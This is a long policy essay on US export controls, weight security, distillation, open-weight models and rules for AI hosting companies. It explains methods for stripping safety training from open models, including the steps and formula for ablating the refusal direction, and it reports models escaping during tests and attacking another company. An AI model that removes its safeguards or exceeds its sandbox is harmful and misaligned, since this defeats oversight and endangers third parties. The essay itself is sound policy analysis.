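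On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a small Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington over the order. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, Legion said the order had cut off its software developers in Canada and caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It asked the judge to set the order aside.

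MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials, according to the Harvard essay. The case was a promising test because Legion could name employees in a friendly country who had lost a tool they used at work.

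The judge never ruled on the question. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, and a week later *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The government can therefore still say that no court has rejected its reading.

A future challenger would face the same problem if officials again lifted an order within weeks. The challenger would also have fewer arguments than in an ordinary case against an agency, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review. They could still argue, as Legion did, that officials had exceeded the powers Congress gave them, or that the order violated the Constitution.

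### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives had already tried to give BIS clearer authority in January 2026, when it passed a bill that would add remote access to the activities covered by the Export Control Reform Act. The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* gives the vote as 369 to 22.

In the debate recorded in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), members of Congress spoke mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. The bill's sponsor, Republican Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Democrat Gabe Amo said existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Republican Bill Huizenga said China shouldn't be able to rent a technology it can't buy.

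Opponents of the June order rely on this debate, arguing that the House had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had power over remote access. This is decent evidence of what members believed in January, but courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from bills that never became law. Congress sometimes passes a bill just to remove a doubt, and Amo's wording is consistent with that reading.

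The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers much more than chips. It defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to reach an item located somewhere else. The item must be under US export jurisdiction, and the Commerce Secretary must decide that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

If the bill had been law on 12 June, Lutnick would have had to find a serious risk, but he would not have needed to argue that a reply to a prompt releases technology. The weights of Fable 5 were an item under US jurisdiction, and a programmer in Toronto was using them over the internet from somewhere other than the data centre. The bill would probably have covered a foreign national in Chicago too, since that person would also be away from the data centre.

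Michael Baumgartner, one of the bill's cosponsors, told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. But the definition refers only to "a foreign person", so a Commerce Secretary could use it against a Canadian as easily as against a Chinese state company.

The bill would also do little about the complaints over procedure. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval. The bill doesn't require him to give an affected company evidence or a chance to respond, so it would not have made the June order any fairer to Anthropic, though it would have made the order easier to defend in court.

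The Senate sent the bill to its banking committee and had not passed it by mid-November. BIS then issued its rule on data centres without the new statute. Like the other pending bills, the bill will expire in January unless the Senate acts first.

### The rule on weights that BIS never enforced

The US government once wrote a general export control for model weights. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly to limit the spread of advanced chips. The rule also created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

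The category excluded published weights. The largest open-weight models at the time, such as Meta's biggest Llama 3.1, were already below the threshold, but the exclusion would have covered larger ones too. A developer would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to a single company in Brazil, but not to post the same weights online for everyone. The practical reason, according to Reddie, is that nobody can contain a file's distribution once it has been published.

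The rule would not have affected Fable 5's customers either. Mayer Brown notes that it covered weights but did not address whether a model itself is technology. It was a rule against moving or sharing secret files, and it would have been most useful for stopping a developer from placing a copy in a country where a rival state could easily get it.

The Trump administration ended the rule in two steps. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Several accounts, including the Harvard essay, say the rule was rescinded then. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says companies were unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026.

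When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations still contained a category for model weights, though BIS had promised not to enforce it. Since November there has been no such category. Unlisted items remain subject to the regulations, and BIS can still restrict them by letter or because of who will receive them. But an American developer can now generally send secret weights to a customer in most countries without a licence. This is odd, because in June the same department required a licence even to let someone in those countries use the model.

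### Stealing the weights

A licence requirement doesn't stop anyone from stealing model weights. The usual guide to defending them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They found 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and tampering with hardware. They also described five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

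| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical effort behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
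| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

According to the RAND report, no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and doing so would take years and help from the national security agencies. This matters most for the danger from a rival state, because a developer at SL3 should be able to keep its weights from a criminal gang but not from a determined government.

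Anthropic claimed roughly this degree of protection when it adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025. It said its defences should stop most non-state attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes aimed specifically at the company from this claim. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the RAND levels directly and recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but this is a target, not evidence of what Google has achieved. Outsiders can rarely check any of these claims, because publishing the details of a company's defences would help attackers.

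Some defences are simple in principle. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. The limit hardly affects customers, because the model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

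Better security also costs money and slows research, since engineers lose easy access to the model. Developers bear the expense and delay themselves, but a theft could harm everyone else, so they have less incentive to protect the weights than the public would want. Requiring SL4 for the most dangerous models would do more to keep weights from a rival than an export licence, which only law-abiding exporters request. The EU requires developers to protect systemic-risk models from theft but doesn't specify a RAND security level.

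### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires only accounts with the provider and a large number of carefully chosen prompts, not a break-in. Developers routinely distil their own models to make small ones that are cheap to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

A language model writes one token at a time, giving a probability to each possible next token. In the simplest form of distillation, the copier adjusts its own model (the "student") to make the original model's answers more probable. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces this quantity:

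loss = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the original model wrote. A token given a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. After millions of examples, the student answers similar prompts in much the same way as the original model, but it has its own weights, which need not resemble the original ones.

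In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it was lobbying for tighter controls on China at the time. The accusation has some bearing on the June dispute because Moonshot makes Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's test, though that doesn't prove Moonshot got the ability from Anthropic.

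Sixteen million exchanges provide very little training data. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 16 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 900 times as many. A company would still need chips, engineers and a strong model of its own before distillation could help it much.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers and found that this method copied style far better than ability. Human raters were impressed at first because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but the models had barely improved on tests of factual knowledge and problem solving, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

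DeepSeek got much better results in 2025 when it distilled its reasoning model, R1, into smaller models. The smaller models were already capable, and most of the roughly 800,000 training examples included R1's step-by-step reasoning as well as the answers. A distilled model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

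These results suggest that distillation can transfer a reasoning method or a narrow skill to a developer that is already close behind. It transfers broad knowledge less well, and it can't copy anything the original model never shows in its answers. The copier also has no reason to train the student model to refuse dangerous requests, so the student may gain the ability without the safeguards.

Hiding the reasoning is therefore one of the more useful defences, and several developers show users only a summary. This makes the answers less valuable as training data, but also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached a conclusion. Providers can also verify customers' identities, look for many accounts that send similar prompts, and warn each other about suspicious accounts. A simple limit on each account would do little, because Anthropic's figures average fewer than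 700 exchanges per account, no more than a keen programmer might have in a few weeks.

An export rule on access would add less than it seems to, because Anthropic already refused to serve companies in China and the people behind the 24,000 accounts lied to get around that. A licence requirement would give Anthropic a stronger reason to catch them, since it could face penalties for serving them, but Anthropic would need the same identity checks to do so. None of these defences helps with an open-weight model, because anyone can run it on their own machines and collect as many answers as they like.

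## Should open-weight models be restricted?

People run their own copies of an open-weight model, so the developer can't see how they use it, keep its safeguards in place or withdraw it.

Model weights are hard to take back once they leak, as Meta found in 2023. It gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed in circulation.

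Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to notice. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker used a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek received no requests that it could have checked for misuse.

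Lawful users value the same features. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in one evening in June, and no government could have cut off their access to a model on the customers' own machines that way.

### How people remove the safeguards

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests only after it has learned how to answer them, so retraining can undo the refusals and leave the knowledge in place. Simon Lermen and colleagues, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), removed the refusals from Meta's largest chat model of the time for less than $200. The House committee estimates that doing the same to the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu would cost a few thousand dollars.

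An attacker may not need to retrain the model at all. While a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Andy Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), used them to switch refusals off:

1. They ran a model on harmful and harmless requests and recorded its activations.
2. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* that marks a request as one to refuse.
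3. They removed that direction from every activation *x*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

If *r* is (1, 0) and *x* is (3, 4), then *r* · *x* is 3 and *x*′ is (0, 4). The model loses what it recorded along *r* and keeps the rest. Anyone with the weights can build this change into them permanently. The researchers tried it on 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. The models largely stopped refusing and did about as well as before on most other tests.

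*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. It clearly no longer refused such requests, though its instructions might not have worked.

### Can safeguards survive retraining?

Some researchers simulate attacks on a model's safeguards during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) repeatedly retrained a model for harmful use and adjusted its original weights so that the retraining would fail. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) found that small changes to an attacker's settings could make the same defence look durable or useless.

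Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better than adding defences after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out material related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They withstood retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the post-training defences tested could withstand.

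It was still a cheap attack. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it needed about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

One Nvidia H100 chip at 40 percent of its peak speed would finish that in under nine hours. A well-funded attacker could continue for months. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right scientific papers could give the model the information it lacked.

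Filtering also deprives the developer's own vetted customers of the knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues tried to confine this knowledge to particular weights that a developer could delete before publication. Restoring it then took seven times as many retraining steps as after a standard method of making a model forget. But their model had only 254 million weights, compared with about a trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K2. Writing for Anthropic in July 2026, Amodei called newer research by the company and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" promising.

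These methods suit biology much better than cybersecurity. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing how to culture a dangerous virus, but finding security flaws takes the same skill as ordinary programming, and a developer could hardly remove that skill without ruining the model for both.

### How far behind are open models?

The danger of a published model depends mostly on what it can do, since nobody can rely on its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. In July the UK's AISI put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, but warned against extending that result to other abilities.

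CAISI found a longer lag. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May. In July it judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which the article describes as about six months older. The gap between their releases was closer to four months, since Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June.

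Open models may also have caught up at building a working attack without human help, the ability that worried officials most in June. According to the House committee, an American frontier developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model did this about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. Whichever developer reported this competes with Zhipu, so an independent test would be useful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, did call Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

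### What a few months are worth

Suppose a new hosted model would help criminals carry out 10 successful attacks a month without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 80 percent of them. Criminals have no other source of this help until four months later, when someone publishes an equally capable open model and they remove its safeguards.

If the hosted model stays on the market, criminals carry out 2 attacks a month with it until the open model arrives. Blocking it therefore prevents 8 attacks. With a lag of seven months, it would prevent 14. In general:

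attacks prevented = *a* × (1 − *s*) × *L*

Here *a* is the number of attacks a month without safeguards, *s* is the share the safeguards stop, and *L* is the lag in months. After the open model appears, blocking the hosted one prevents no further attacks.

Delaying the open model would achieve more than blocking the hosted one. Each month without the open model, criminals carry out 2 attacks instead of 10, so a four-month delay prevents 32. Better safeguards on hosted models increase what a government gains by delaying an open equivalent and reduce what it gains by blocking the hosted one. But a government can only delay developers it has power over, so an American ban on publication would not delay a model released in Beijing.

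These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out defenders, who can use the lag to repair their software. If Zhipu's model did match Mythos Preview in September, the companies with early access since April had about five months to repair their systems. That is enough for a company that needs three months but not for one that needs a year. An order like the one in June wastes part of that time because it also takes the tool away from defenders.

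A block might also lengthen the lag a little, since a foreign developer can't distil a model it can't reach.

### Four measures under one name

When people talk about restricting open models, they may mean any of four measures that affect different people.

| Measure | Who must obey | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publication | Developers in the country | Foreign developers can keep publishing |
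| Ban on business use | Domestic companies that use the models | Criminals and foreign users keep their copies |
| Testing before release | Developers | A model that fails may still come out, unless the law forbids it |
| Disclosure of use | Companies that use the models | A company may not know which model a product is built on |

### Washington's change of mind

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being. The agency thought there was too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended collecting evidence about risks, setting thresholds for action, and acting if a model crossed them. It also wanted officials to judge open-weight models by their marginal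 risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology.

The Trump administration was initially even friendlier to open models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, contrasted the administration's position with that of the policymakers who had debated a ban a year earlier.

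On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, US officials began considering measures that would have effectively banned access to Chinese open models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the administration was also weighing sanctions on Chinese developers over alleged theft of American technology through distillation.

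Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the US government to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which already included Zhipu. Americans need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on the list, but the list doesn't generally stop them from downloading what those organisations have published.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

American companies that use open-weight models objected quickly. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter on 22 July. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded said their products ran on open-weight models.

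Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed. Microsoft's list of signatories includes OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, but not Anthropic.

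Many of the signatories have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia. Start-ups want cheap models, and cloud companies can rent out the machines that run them.

After people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated one. He argued that banning use by American businesses would protect US developers from competition and do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

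The testing would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a small team that publishes its models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises this objection in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), but thinks the right answer is to exempt less capable models, as Amodei proposes. The firm adds that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

### The measures since September

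The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The first actual ban was much narrower. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order that became public in October excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' computer systems.

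A restriction that names one company leaves models from its Chinese competitors available. In September, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations.

On 18 November, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. It is unclear from the report, carried by the Hindustan Times, whether the plan has much support. The requirement would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage such use without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb said it runs overwhelmingly on American models and uses the few Chinese ones only through approved US providers.

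Two days later, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the chairmen also considered whether American companies have to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones.

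The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The chairmen propose an American open-weight programme as well, with public computing power and federal agencies as customers.

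### What a ban on business use would achieve

Amodei is right that a ban on business use does very little to prevent misuse. A criminal abroad can still download the model, and the attack on the South Korean banks would have been just as easy even if every American company had stopped using DeepSeek.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, compares this argument to the claim that only outlaws would have guns if guns were illegal. Governments ban many things that determined people can still get. He wants to ban open models that fail a safety test and enforce the ban through download sites and cloud companies. That would deter casual users, and many attackers are not very skilled or patient. But a gun ban gradually shrinks the supply of guns, whereas one remaining copy of a weights file can supply everyone who wants it.

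The House chairmen were mainly worried about other dangers, including dependence on Chinese models. They compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks kept buying because it was cheap, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing can't switch off a model that runs on an American company's computers, but the company would have a problem later, when it needed a newer version. Some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. China has also proposed new export controls, which Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads as a signal that it could cut off the supply of open models.

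Their other worry is that Chinese models may have flaws that ordinary security tests miss. In a November column, Uren (2026) calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since the same could be true of any AI system. But there is some evidence for the worry. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code up to 50 percent more often when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had intended this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects.

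For a power station or a government network, that is reason enough to avoid the models, and substitutes exist. For a company that uses one to sort customer complaints, precautions may be enough. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files for tampering.

A general ban could also make the models harder to track. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 percent of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. Such figures don't include copies on private machines. Anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. A company that faces a penalty for using Chinese models has little reason to ask where a supplier's model came from.

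Disclosure gives companies less reason to hide which models they use, though they may still prefer not to know. Disclosure would work better if suppliers had to pass on the same information, as the proposed bill of materials would require. Public pressure may already have some effect, since Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

### What lawful users would lose

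Restrictions would cost businesses considerably. According to Uren, the committees found that hosted American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as hosted Chinese ones. He considers American open models weaker than Chinese ones.

Restricting open-weight models would take away tools that security teams would struggle to replace. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack because hosted models refused. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says providers may also refuse to help security testers who have written permission. Lawyers and others who handle confidential material need models that keep it on their own machines. Providers could meet some of these needs by placing fewer restrictions on vetted professionals. Mishcon de Reya prefers this tiered access to a choice between unrestricted local models and closed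 services.

Researchers also need the weights. Arditi and his colleagues could not have found the refusal direction with only chat access to a model, and outside researchers can't check whether a safeguard survives retraining unless they can retrain the model.

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, argues that free Chinese models could destroy the investment that pays for frontier research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that if customers value the most advanced abilities, they will keep paying for them, and if they don't, those abilities aren't worth the extra price. This answers the complaint about competition but doesn't address safety, because the price a customer will pay doesn't include the harm other people might do with the same model.

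The open letter claims that openness helps defenders, but that depends on the field. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. Amodei expects defence to be slower in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The Hugging Face case therefore supports open models for cyber defence but provides little evidence about models that can help make pathogens.

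An essay in Just Security argues that banning American developers from publishing open-weight models would steer universities, start-ups and foreign governments to Chinese models without slowing China down. A ban would also remove very little danger as long as the best open models are Chinese and the American ones are weaker. That would change if a US company planned to publish a model well ahead of anything already available for download.

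### Testing before publication

MacCarthy writes that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, which he finds hard to defend. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the review covered the hosted model but not the published one, it would exempt the version that Meta can't withdraw.

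Opponents of such tests say they are pointless because an attacker will remove whatever safeguards the model had when it passed. Testing the model after removing its safeguards would address this objection. MacCarthy instead points out that closed models can lose their safeguards too, for instance through fine-tuning. This is a weaker answer, because a provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data and close the account.

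Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested the risks by retraining the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Eric Wallace and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and on biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open models, so OpenAI released the models. This kind of test works only if the testers try about as hard as a real attacker would, and they can't anticipate techniques that someone invents after the release.

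Testing an open-weight model achieves little if the developer can still publish it after it fails. The power to block a release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, which a regulator can still restrict if allowing the release proves to be a mistake. The European Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but the order can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

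A regulator could also ask the developer to offer a new model as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights. Users and outside testers would find some of its dangerous abilities while the developer could still switch it off. Open models are already four to seven months behind the frontier, so a wait of four to seven months would roughly double the time defenders have.

None of this binds Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Zhipu. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, which threaten it too. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to pass the tests, to give China a reason to cooperate. China's proposed export controls could keep more Chinese weights off the internet than any American ban, though China is probably proposing them more to protect its technology than to prevent misuse.

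### Can the law stop publication?

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Before a launch, a developer may send secret weights to foreign staff or to a foreign company that will host the model. BIS could require a licence for those transfers, which would at least give it notice of the release.

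Stopping the publication itself is harder because published material is generally exempt. BIS would have to write an exception, as it did for firearms. Since 2020 it has kept control of certain files for making guns even when someone posts them online, provided the file is ready to load into a machine that makes the weapon. A weights file is also ready to run, but it has far more lawful uses than a file for making a gun.

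Any such rule would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

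The court's reasoning about source code may not apply to weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still classes a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. For films, the Supreme Court has required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and give the publisher prompt access to a court. A licensing law for weights with the same protections would be easier to defend than a letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic.

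## Should the companies that run models for others be restricted?

Most people who use an AI model rely on a company to run it. That company has an account for each customer, usually receives requests in readable form, and can refuse further requests. A chip maker can't do any of this after selling a chip, nor can a developer after publishing a model's weights.

### Who runs models, and what can they see?

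Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI serve their own models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell other developers' models through their clouds. Independent hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten run open-weight models and charge customers to use them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes a tool for spotting unauthorised AI programs on office computers, also lists services from Nvidia, Hugging Face and the Dutch company Nebius. Routers such as OpenRouter pass each request to one of many hosts.

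| Business | What it can normally see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Account, requests and answers | The model, for one customer or for everyone |
| Cloud reselling models | Account and requests, though contracts may limit who reads them | Its own copy of the model |
| Independent host | Account, requests and answers | Its own copy, while other hosts keep theirs |
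| Router | Account and the requests passing through | Its own route to a model, though customers can go straight to a host |
| Cloud renting out bare machines | Account, bill and amount of computation | The machine |

Resale makes it harder for hosts to identify users. A host that receives a request through a router may know only which router sent it. After the June order, the National Law Review advised businesses to check whether any managed service or secondary platform was still sending their requests to the restricted models.

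OpenRouter's usage figures are among the few public data on this market. Uren reports that 60 percent of its American token requests went to open-weight models in August 2026. In October its three most popular models were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and models run on private machines, so they don't show what share of all American AI use involves Chinese models.

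Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through US-based providers. If so, the Chinese developers never receive its data, and US regulators have power over every company involved. This arrangement doesn't fix flaws in the models. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

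### Identity checks

In January 2024 the US government proposed that cloud companies be required to find out who their customers are, as banks must. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would then have to form a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. If the customer was a company, they would also have to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it. They would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

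No final rule appears to have followed. Part of the proposal, on reporting foreign customers who train large AI models, relied on a Biden order that President Trump has since revoked. The identity checks rely on an order that Trump signed at the end of his first term, under a national emergency over cyberattacks. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) records that he renewed that emergency in March 2026. The Commerce Department could therefore probably still finish this part.

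The proposal would probably miss most users of hosted models. It covers services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". Someone who rents a bare server chooses what to run on it, so the cloud company would have to identify them. Someone who sends prompts to a model that Together AI has already loaded doesn't choose the software in the same way. (The bureau describes the category broadly enough to include proxy services, so lawyers could argue about this.)

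The rule would reduce Americans' privacy as well as foreigners', because a company has to ask Americans for proof too in order to tell the two groups apart. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, makes this point in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. The group also objected to keeping so much personal data for so long.

Other critics doubted that the checks would catch serious attackers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a Washington technology think tank, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts to get into American infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred programmes based on good security practice. The Chamber speaks for businesses that would bear the cost, but attackers do use valid accounts. In a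 lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its hosted AI service and reselling that access. A check at sign-up would have approved the honest customers whose credentials were allegedly stolen.

A model's users are also harder to check than the companies that train models. Ansari notes that customers who train models are typically large and commit to long jobs, while hosts receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. One account may belong to an app with a million users, and the host knows only the company behind the app.

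Some developers already check who their customers are. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify a government-issued identity document before their software can use some of its advanced models. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name and gives investigators a lead. Such checks are worthwhile for the most capable models but hard to justify for a small model that anyone can run on a laptop.

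### Limits by nationality or ownership

A host has to know whether foreign users are permanent residents of the United States, as well as their citizenship, to enforce a limit like the one in the June order, which exempted permanent residents. Anthropic had no checks for this, so it shut off access for everyone. The National Law Review also advised business customers to check fallback settings and model aliases, which can send a request to a restricted model without anyone choosing it.

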